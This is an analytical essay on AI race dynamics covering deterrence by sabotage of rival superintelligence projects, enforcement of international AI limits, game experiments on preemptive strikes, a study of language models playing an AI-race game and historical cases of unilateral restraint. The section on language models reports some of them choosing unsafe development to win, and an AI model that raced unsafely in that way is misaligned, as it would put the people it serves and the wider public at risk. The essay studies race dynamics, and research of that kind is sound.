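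These proposals conflict with MAIM, which relies on projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily fortified race would cause panic. Much of the disagreement is about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small, uneven steps, with some fields advancing long before others, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden shift might still attack.

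If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, states have less reason to attack, and it is harder to tell when a rival has crossed the threshold for an attack. If progress is extremely sudden, states have a strong reason to attack but may not have time. MAIM is most plausible between these extremes, where a recursion is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to detect and disrupt.

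### Sabotage to enforce an agreed limit

States could instead agree on a limit first and reserve sabotage for violations. MIRI cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. Under his proposal, member states would be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if a country outside the agreement used it to violate the ban. Hendrycks and Khoja also connect sabotage with agreements, because they doubt wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations.

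An agreement could correct several of MAIM's weaknesses. States could explicitly forbid something observable, such as a data centre above a certain size. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests they could also ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, track AI chips and let each other monitor sites. They could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres or chip factories.

Better monitoring would make an alarm far more reliable. In the earlier calculation, an alarm had only a 31% chance of being correct. If inspectors detect 90% of forbidden projects and raise a false alarm in 1% of other cases, that chance rises to 91%, even if violations are no more common. That is just above the 88% the paused actor required.

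Each state would also have more to gain from restraint, because it would know that its rivals were under the same limit. The response to a violation could begin with severe economic sanctions, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention as a possible baseline for enforcement. A state that had accepted the limit would have less reason to see a narrow response as an attempt to dominate it.

However, a country that never joined the agreement could regard a strike on its territory as ordinary aggression. Yudkowsky's proposal includes strikes on such countries. A nuclear power could also still retaliate, so enforcement still depends on whether the other members fear the forbidden project more than war. Another commitment problem is that a member that disabled a violator's project could then break the limit itself. The violator would be more likely to back down if inspectors also monitored the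 states threatening it.

An agreement to limit AI would also be easier to enforce if states adopted it before they had AI systems that can automate AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that once such systems exist, a country might break out quickly even with limited computing power. States might then have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones, and it would be hard to verify that nobody had kept a copy. Inspectors can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can find copies of a system.

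## Experiments on fear, first strikes and racing

A threat of sabotage may restrain a rival or frighten it into attacking first, and theory alone is not enough to tell which is more likely. Experimenters have studied similar choices by giving volunteers small sums of money and letting them attack, sabotage or outpace each other. These games are far simpler than a contest between governments, but they let an experimenter remove one motive at a time and see whether people still attack.

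### Attacks with nothing to gain

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) introduced a game in which neither player profits from attacking. Two strangers at separate computers each have 1,500 yen and a limited time to press a button. If neither presses it, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer retaliate.

When both players had a working button, about half of them attacked. In another version, only one of the two had a working button, so that player had no attack to fear. Only spite could explain an attack in this version, and just one of 26 players attacked. In a second study of 132 players, where both players again had working buttons, 30% attacked.

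*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a repeat of the experiment with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each had 1,000 yen, and a victim lost only 500. This time 19% attacked. Attackers rated their earlier concern that the other player would press first at an average of 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the others. Only five of the 34 attackers said they would be happier with a successful attack than with mutual restraint. Some may have been justifying themselves, since they answered after the game, but the version with one working button also points to fear and doesn't rely on self-reports.

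Each student also belonged to one of two groups, based on which of two painters they preferred, and students attacked members of the other group exactly as often as members of their own. These groups had no history of conflict, so the result is weak evidence about rival states.

Governments and firms usually make decisions in groups. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, had 399 students play alone or in groups of three, with five minutes to decide. About 40% attacked when one person faced another, and groups facing groups attacked at a similar rate, so discussion did not make people noticeably more peaceful. Groups facing a single person attacked about twice as often, although Mifune and colleagues had expected people to fear groups more than individuals. One possible reason is that a lone attacker could cost a group 1,200 yen in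 total, while the group could cost that person only 400.

### When the fear was justified

Simunovic concludes in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a summary of her thesis, that many people attack without reasonable expectation that the other player wants to. But the payoffs make some of these attacks look sensible. Assuming each player is equally likely to be first when both press the button, we can calculate how likely the other player must be to attack for attacking to earn more on average than waiting.

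| Game between two individuals | Victim's loss | Attacking pays if the other's chance of attacking is above | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first study | 1,000 of 1,500 yen | 18% | About 50% |
| 2013, second study | 1,000 of 1,500 yen | 18% | 30% |
| 2016 | 400 of 500 yen | 40% | About 40% |
| 2017 | 500 of 1,000 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the first study, a player could expect to earn about 1,175 yen by attacking and 1,000 by waiting. Fear was justified because so many other players were afraid, as in Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar. In the 2017 study, a player could expect to earn about 861 yen by attacking and 904 by waiting, so attackers either overestimated the danger or gave it more weight than the money alone would justify.

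People also attacked less when the victim stood to lose a smaller share of the money, as Schelling's reasoning would suggest. But this comparison is between separate studies, and the 2017 researchers call for an experiment that varies the damage directly.

It is less clear that attackers need to feel afraid. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that its professor Nir Halevy found that preemptive strikes have more to do with a lack of hope than with fear. In one of his studies, published in 2017, people who recalled a hopeful experience attacked less often than people who recalled a frightening or happy one. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* (Liu, Song and Li, 2022) found instead that people who saw their partner as a threat felt more fear and more hope, and were more likely to attack. In a 2023 commentary, *Fear can promote competition, defensive aggression,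 and dominance complementarity*, Halevy accepts that fear can prompt a preemptive strike.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate expecting an attack from feeling frightened. In the 2017 button game, attackers and non-attackers differed by 1.75 points in how concerned they had been that the other player would move first, but by only 0.8 points in how anxious they had felt. If expectations matter more, reassurance has to change what a rival expects to happen, not just calm it.

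### Arms races over several rounds

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) studied fear in a longer relationship. Two players accumulate earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less afterwards and cannot strike back. The study used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. Players did not strike out of pure spite, but they strongly feared that others would, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. As many as 80% of participants struck, according to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), which later added weapons to the game.

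In this later experiment, 228 students at Monash University in Australia played in pairs for up to 13 rounds. A player usually earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars a round and could spend one dollar on a "rocket". A strike cost 1.50 dollars. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all past earnings and 90% of future ones. If both had the same number, the strike ruined both players, and if the attacker had fewer, it ruined only the attacker. Because strikes earned the attacker nothing, players who cared only about money, and expected the same of others, would have bought no rockets and attacked nobody.

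| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 45% | $7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | $7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, rockets visible | 30 | 70% | $2.43 |
| As above, with trade | 26 | 27% | $3.27 |

When rockets were visible and the players started equal, no player attacked while the two were equal. But in 17 pairs one player moved ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared.

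When rockets were hidden, one player also moved ahead in 16 pairs, but neither player attacked in any of those pairs. The three strikes in this version all ruined both players, and one was a mistake. Players who could not tell whether they would survive an attack mostly avoided the risk. Secrecy discouraged attacks, but it did not reduce spending on weapons, so the arms race continued.

Openness helps Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold each other to a safe pace. The rocket game has no agreed speed limit, and information about the other side is mainly useful for choosing when to attack. Disclosure may therefore be safer for firms that can only compete on speed than for states that can also destroy each other's projects.

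A permanent imbalance made strikes more common. In nine of the 30 pairs with a head start, the stronger player struck in the first round. Another nine pairs stayed peaceful, and seven of these had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came at a gap of half a rocket. This fits the theory that close contests are the most dangerous, but every pair began half a rocket apart, so the earliest strikes had to happen at that gap.

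When players could trade, the proportion of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%. In each round, they could divide seven dollars if they agreed on how, and a strike ended these opportunities. The weaker player was still a potential threat, but striking now meant giving up income.

The same researchers also tested the commitment problem behind preventive war. In Abbink, Dong and Huang's *Preventive Wars* (2022), a rising power twice offers to divide something of value, and a declining power accepts or fights. Between the two offers, the rising power becomes more likely to win a war. There were fewer wars when this shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself, as Powell's model predicts. Communication and repeated play also reduced wars. In a strict reading of Powell's model, talk without a binding promise should not help, because the rising power would still break its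 word once it was stronger. People seem to give non-binding promises some weight, at least in a laboratory.

### Sabotage for a prize

People rarely attacked without fear in the button game, where they had nothing to gain, but some do sabotage rivals for gain. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) had students choose how much effort to make and how much to damage their competitors' output, both at a cost to themselves. Students sabotaged more when the difference between the winner's and losers' pay was larger, as contest theory predicts.

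In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010), students prepared envelopes for mailing and then assessed each other's output, so they could harm a competitor by giving a low count or a poor rating. They did this more when the best worker received a prize than when everyone was paid by the piece. Students who expected sabotage also worked less, and the prize increased effort only when sabotage was impossible.

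A race for a valuable technology combines the two motives. An actor that would never attack out of spite may still attack to win the prize, so its rivals have more reason to fear an attack than the players in the button game did. Competitors could also respond to the threat of sabotage by hiding or protecting their work, which the envelope workers could not do.

### Avoiding a shared loss

These games leave out the fear of a disaster that harms everyone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, came closer to including it by asking groups of ten students to contribute money to prevent a loss that would fall on the whole group. Most groups prevented the loss when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. When they knew only a range, cooperation collapsed and the loss nearly always followed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little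 difference.

An invented example shows why it matters whether players know the danger point. Ten players each lose 50 in a disaster, and each contribution costs 1. If they know that 150 contributions are enough and they are one short, whoever pays the last 1 avoids a personal loss of 50. Now suppose the number required is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, one more contribution lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the player who pays 1 for it. Each player therefore does better by not contributing, even though paying 20 each would remove the risk and leave them all better off than if the disaster struck.

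Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep to a safety threshold because they know where it is, but AI developers have no agreed estimate of when their systems become dangerous. The student groups all faced the same serious loss, and those that didn't know the danger point still failed to prevent it. Getting developers to agree on a specific limit, even a somewhat arbitrary one, may therefore achieve more than persuading them that a disaster would be terrible.

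### A race between two invented companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an online game that 340 people completed in pairs. Each person ran a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 units of money, or the two split it if they were level. Each round also paid a smaller amount.

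| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Within a single round, unsafe development is always the better choice. At the end, however, a winner or tied player who developed unsafely may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the smaller payments. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of a setback.

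Only a winner who acted unsafely risks a setback. Losers keep their smaller payments however reckless they were, and the winner's setback does not harm them. The experiment therefore tests how people take private risks to win, but it cannot test whether fear of a shared disaster restrains them.

The design even rewards narrowly losing. Under the 90% ceiling, a player whose rival always chooses unsafe can expect 6.8 units by also choosing unsafe in every round. A player who instead chooses safe in the first round and unsafe in every later one finishes just behind, faces no setback and can expect 16.6 units. Finishing second would not protect the player in a race where a disaster hits everyone.

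Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be safer under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The only significant differences between ceilings involved the 10% ceiling, which the researchers added later.

This fits poorly with models in which actors respond closely to the size of the danger. In the researchers' evolutionary model, players tend to imitate more successful strategies. At its main setting, the model predicts unsafe choices 98% of the time under the 60% ceiling and only 2% under the 90% ceiling. It fitted the data best when the researchers assumed much more random behaviour and a much weaker response to payoffs.

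The rival's previous choice mattered more. After a rival chose unsafely, the odds that a player would be unsafe in the next round roughly doubled. Players tended to match their rival's caution or haste, as in models where these choices are strategic complements. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it does not prove one choice caused the next.

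The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players in a pair had just been safe, players who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and only narrowly. In simpler analyses that did not separate players by their last moves, being behind had no such effect, and if anything the leaders were slightly less safe. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a competitor who is close behind will gamble.

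### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and compared the results with the human data. It used the same payoffs and private risk, so it does not test fear of a shared disaster either.

| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
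| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models (Google) | 73% to 83% |

The models differed from people in the variety of their play as well as in caution. Between them, human players followed all eleven of the common patterns that Pham and colleagues identified, while most models kept to a few. When the researchers sorted play into four broad human styles, 99% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into the most cautious one, compared with 39% of the human games. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human figure, but about half of its games matched none of the eleven patterns.

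The best predictor of behavior also varied between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for humans, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. In larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the instructions gave its company a risk-seeking boss, it was instead unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%).

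Some models may not have been able to follow the game. When Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly predicted the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not report this test for the models in the table, so it is unclear how many of those had the same problem. Still, a model's choice of "safe" in this game is poor evidence that it would be careful elsewhere, and experiments with models cannot replace experiments with people.

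### Role-play exercises

Role-play comes closer to the decisions that governments and companies face. In Intelligence Rising, players act as states and AI companies and react to new technology, crises and each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. It describes races as destabilising and reports that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity was another recurring theme.

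The games had a much weaker design than the laboratory studies. They had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether a race broke out because of the players' fears, the rules or how the facilitators ran the session. The facilitators also interpreted the results, and players lost nothing real if their imaginary country met with disaster. Such exercises are useful for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, but not for estimating how often anyone would make them.

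### From small stakes to states and firms

The best-supported finding is that fear of being attacked can cause an attack that neither side wanted. Removing the other player's ability to attack almost eliminated strikes, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between worry and aggression. But these experiments provide little evidence on whether fear of a rival's victory has the same effect, and none of them lets a player who fears a shared disaster pay to stop the rival who might cause it.

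Larger stakes could make people either more or less willing to attack than they were in these games. A victim in the 2017 button game lost the equivalent of about 4.50 US dollars. People who would press a button to protect that sum might hesitate to start a war, but they might also tolerate less risk if a rival could destroy their country. In most of these games, attacking also costs little, and a successful first strike makes the attacker safe. A state that attacks a nuclear power's data centre can't be sure of that safety. The rocket game included the danger of mutual ruin, and players almost never deliberately accepted that danger.

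Governments and firms also have advisers, intelligence and time. Almost everyone who pressed the button in the original game did so within the first second, whereas a government can usually ask questions before it strikes. It can also use that time to convince itself that an attack is necessary. The students in the laboratory had no voters, shareholders or generals pressuring them, and few had any history with their opponent. The 2017 researchers also note that their participants came from a rich, educated and democratic society with strong norms against aggression.

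For these reasons, comparisons between versions of the same game are more useful than the attack rates of 19% and 50%, which are not estimates of how likely a state would be to attack. The comparisons give some reason to expect that a rival will be less likely to strike if it has less to fear, more to lose, or no clear view of a temporary advantage. Laboratory experiments cannot establish whether these effects are large enough to matter between states.

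## Historical cases of stopping first

Governments and scientists have sometimes held back before their rivals agreed to do the same, with far more at stake than in a laboratory game. Some rivals followed within weeks, while others saw the restraint as a trick or a sign of a secret programme.

### Physicists who withheld their results

In 1939 a few refugee physicists in the United States tried to stop German scientists from learning how to release nuclear energy. They continued their research and withheld only the results. They feared a Nazi victory more than a disaster that would hit everyone. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructs the attempt from archives and interviews.

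The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February 1939, a few weeks after hearing that other scientists had split the uranium nucleus. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing if splitting the nucleus released neutrons, because these might split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered the idea with "Nuts!" but later agreed to accept a majority decision.

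Joliot's group published first, reporting in March that neutrons were indeed released. Szilard still wanted the Columbia group to stay silent, because they would know Joliot's results while he did not know theirs, and he would eventually have to join them. A laboratory can keep its lead when it stops publishing, but it may lose that lead if it stops working.

By early April, leading British physicists, Niels Bohr and a competing laboratory in Washington had agreed to cooperate, but Joliot refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his group could lose the credit and the money for its work on nuclear power. He also expected the news to reach Germany anyway. In addition, an American press release had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already announced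 the same discovery.

In its next paper, on 22 April, the French group estimated that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and German and British scientists alerted their governments, which began to support research. Weart judges that Szilard's plan had come very close to succeeding.

A second attempt to restrict publication on fission worked better. In June 1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The papers would eventually be published with their original dates, so authors risked losing less credit by waiting. Fermi had already agreed, reluctantly, to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. German scientists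 measured this themselves, got it wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of.

In the Soviet Union, the lack of Western publications on nuclear research raised suspicions of a secret bomb project. According to a Scientific Russia note on the birth of the physicist Georgy Flerov, he looked through foreign journals in 1942 while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend building one. Flerov had a particular reason to notice the silence, because he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and American physicists had not responded. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that this lack of response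 helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

The silence was only one of several clues. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit intelligence reports with raising the Kremlin's interest after Germany invaded in June 1941. The Wilson Center attributes Stalin's first, small programme of 1942–43 to both his scientists and his spies. Still, Flerov's inference was reasonable. When scientists suddenly stop publishing on a promising subject, a rival cannot easily tell whether they have stopped working on it or started working in secret.

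### The hydrogen bomb that nobody gave up

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, American officials secretly debated whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. A committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against an all-out effort. Most of its members hoped the United States could set an example by not building the weapon. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and expected existing methods to detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. President Truman decided in January 1950 to continue the work.

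Stalin never had any American restraint on the hydrogen bomb to respond to. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have pressed ahead in either case. Sakharov was a junior physicist who knew the project but not Stalin's thinking, though the dates support his view. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, his group joined the Soviet study of a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before the American debate over whether to build one.

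Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* that the United States could safely have delayed developing the hydrogen bomb even if Stalin did not. He thought American fission weapons would have been enough of a deterrent while the United States caught up. In November 1952 the United States tested an ordinary fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, compared with 400 kilotons for the first Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953. The Soviet Union did not test a much more powerful type until late 1955.

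Sakharov and York could both be right. Stalin might have tried to exploit a pause, and the United States might still have lost little by pausing. Whether a rival will also stop is a separate question from how much the first side loses if the rival doesn't.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that his government faced growing criticism of such weapons during the Vietnam War. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also given Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies that described the weapons as risky and of limited use. The United States already had a large nuclear arsenal, so it gave up little by ending the programme.

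At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme and use genetic engineering to make more effective germs. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. In 1972 the Soviet government nevertheless signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no inspections. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme's central agency, describes more than forty sites.

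The American halt was unusually visible. Journalists watched the stockpile being destroyed, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former weapons laboratories that the government was turning over to cancer research. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the weapons programme that American research was continuing. The usual story, according to Zilinskas, was that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. Visitors could confirm that a laboratory had been converted, but they could not rule out weapons work elsewhere in the country.

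Some senior Soviet intelligence officials probably knew that the United States had really stopped. Zilinskas thinks they may not have passed this on, because Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to help get money for weapons. In 1970, an American army journal published an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant official approval, so Soviet officers may have assumed the American one had it too.

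Others had their own reasons to want the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership, wanted to modernise a field that decades of political interference had ruined. Several of his former colleagues told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that he had no interest in weapons but knew that a military purpose would bring in money. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened those officers' argument, although they lost the debate.

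American intelligence may have made matters worse. Leitenberg and Zilinskas believe that it spread false stories about a continuing secret American programme (*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). They argue that Soviet officials increased production of anthrax weapons because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. In *Polyakov’s Run*, Garthoff (2000) also asks whether American intelligence had been too clever in deceiving the Soviets. A government that wants a rival to believe in its restraint has to stop its own agencies from suggesting otherwise.

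The Soviet documents remain secret, and the scientists who have spoken were not senior enough to know why the leadership decided as it did. Zilinskas infers that it wanted weapons that its enemies didn't know about and couldn't defend against. If so, a rival that had stopped its own program was an opportunity. The Soviet program endangered the country's own citizens as well as its enemies. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people.

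### The testing halt of 1958–61

Nuclear tests are much harder to hide than laboratory work, because large explosions shake the ground and those in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris. By the late 1950s, people in many countries were worried about this fallout, which also reached the testing countries' own populations.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, just after it finished a large series of tests and just before the United States began one. American officials dismissed the announcement as propaganda and went ahead. In August, after Western and Soviet experts agreed that a network of stations could detect most explosions, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. Both sides tested heavily in the weeks before that date, and the Soviet Union set off two more explosions in early November.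 The two countries and Britain then stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty.

Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. Over the next two months it exploded dozens of bombs, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not begin a new series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

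The halt had been easy to observe, but the preparations for ending it had been harder to detect. A series of tests takes months to organise, and the Soviet Union could do this work while still keeping its promise not to test. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the detection lag was almost zero for a test and several months for the preparations.

### Osgood's small steps and Kennedy's announcement

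In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed reducing such risks through "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a small concession in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy, and carries it out on schedule whether or not the other side has promised anything. It also invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger.

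Each step has to be small enough that the first side could still defend itself if the rival took advantage. If that happened, the first side would resist that particular move but remain willing to continue. Osgood also wanted the rival to be able to check each step, and he wanted a series of steps because a suspicious rival would probably dismiss the first as a trick. Under GRIT, the first side is therefore more patient than in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a conditional slowdown, where any breach leads to racing forever. Its patience gives a distrustful rival time to change its mind but also lets a dishonest one collect several concessions before it has to give anything back.

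In March 1962, after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, President Kennedy said that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. But on 10 June 1963, he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He could do this because the promise covered only explosions that the United States could detect from outside the Soviet Union. It left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes.

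Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban on all but underground tests. American, British and Soviet ministers signed the treaty on 5 August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called the exchange "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a test of ideas like Osgood's.

It is hard to tell how much Kennedy's pledge to stop atmospheric testing contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty. Khrushchev had already agreed to receive negotiators in Moscow, as Kennedy announced in the same speech, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. The treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race, since both countries continued testing underground for decades.

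### The Soviet halt of 1985–87

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

American officials could see that Soviet testing had stopped. In 1986 the Soviet Union let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake sensors near its main test site. But the Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union had finished its latest series of tests before stopping, while the United States still needed to test new weapons and check old ones. The administration also doubted that it could detect very small explosions. It declined to stop testing and instead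 invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada, which would have helped verify an older limit on the size of explosions.

Gorbachev said testing drove a dangerous arms race, while Reagan's officials thought an untested arsenal would be a less reliable deterrent. Better sensors could ease the American officials' doubts about cheating, but wouldn't change their belief that testing was useful.

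Stopping first succeeded a few years later. Gorbachev announced another halt to nuclear testing in October 1991, and Congress imposed one on the United States in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and many American politicians no longer saw new warheads as urgent. The 1991 halt was no easier to reverse than the earlier one, but the United States had much less reason to refuse to join it.

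### Withdrawals without a treaty in 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

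The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons, far faster than they could have negotiated a treaty. The United States gave up little of military value, since Germany had reunited and the Soviet army was leaving eastern Europe, where many of the weapons would have landed. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, both governments also had reason to fear that nuclear weapons spread across a disintegrating country might fall into the wrong hands, and Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev a reason to bring them under tighter control.

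Neither side accepted inspections, and the withdrawals worked quickly without them. But American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and without inspections nobody could settle the dispute.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues signed a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about bacteria that might resist antibiotics, produce toxins or carry genes from tumour viruses. The signers included some of the field's leaders, so they were postponing their own work too.

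Biologists appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They continued to postpone the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

The biologists who paused their work in 1974 competed for discoveries, but the people most likely to catch an escaped germ were the staff of the laboratory that made it, so each laboratory had a reason to be careful even if its rivals were not. The pause lasted only months, and anyone who broke it would have had to hide the result from journals and funders. Joliot had feared in 1939 that others would publish while he waited, whereas a biologist in 1974 had less to fear because leading competitors had already announced that they would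 wait too.

The pause could not restrain scientists who did not need to publish. The Soviet leadership had already decided to use genetic engineering in weapons, though most Soviet microbiologists were still far behind their Western colleagues in 1974.

### What separates matched from unmatched restraint

The table compares the seven cases in which someone actually held back. It leaves out the hydrogen bomb, and its entries on cost and fear are judgments.

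| Restraint | Could rivals check it? | How easily could the first side resume? | Cost to the first side | Did rivals fear the same thing? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding fission results, 1939 | Partly | Immediately | Lost credit | Partly | Joliot refused |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Not fully | Slowly | Low | No | Soviet programme grew |
| All nuclear tests, 1958 | Yes, for large tests | After months of preparation | Moderate | Partly | Matched until 1961 |
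| Tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | Yes | After months of preparation | Low | Yes | Treaty within two months |
| All nuclear tests, 1985 | Mostly | After some preparation | Moderate | No | Not matched |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Poorly | Slowly for destroyed weapons | Low | Yes | Largely matched |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mostly, through journals and funders | Immediately | Some months' delay | Yes | Matched |

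Seven cases are too few to separate four causes, especially when the causes overlap. The cases are also not a fair sample, because historians write about dramatic successes and failures, while a government that quietly held back, and whose rival did the same, may have left no record. No one can observe what would have happened otherwise. The Soviet Union might have expanded its biological programme even if Nixon had continued the American one, and Khrushchev might have signed the treaty without Kennedy's speech.

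Subject to those limits, the cases suggest that a rival is more likely to match a step it can see, though visibility alone doesn't determine whether it will. The United States could see the Soviet halt of 1985 and did not match it, while the American withdrawals of 1991 were hard to check and the Soviet Union matched them within days. Visibility mattered most when a rival was willing to stop but worried about cheating, as in 1963.

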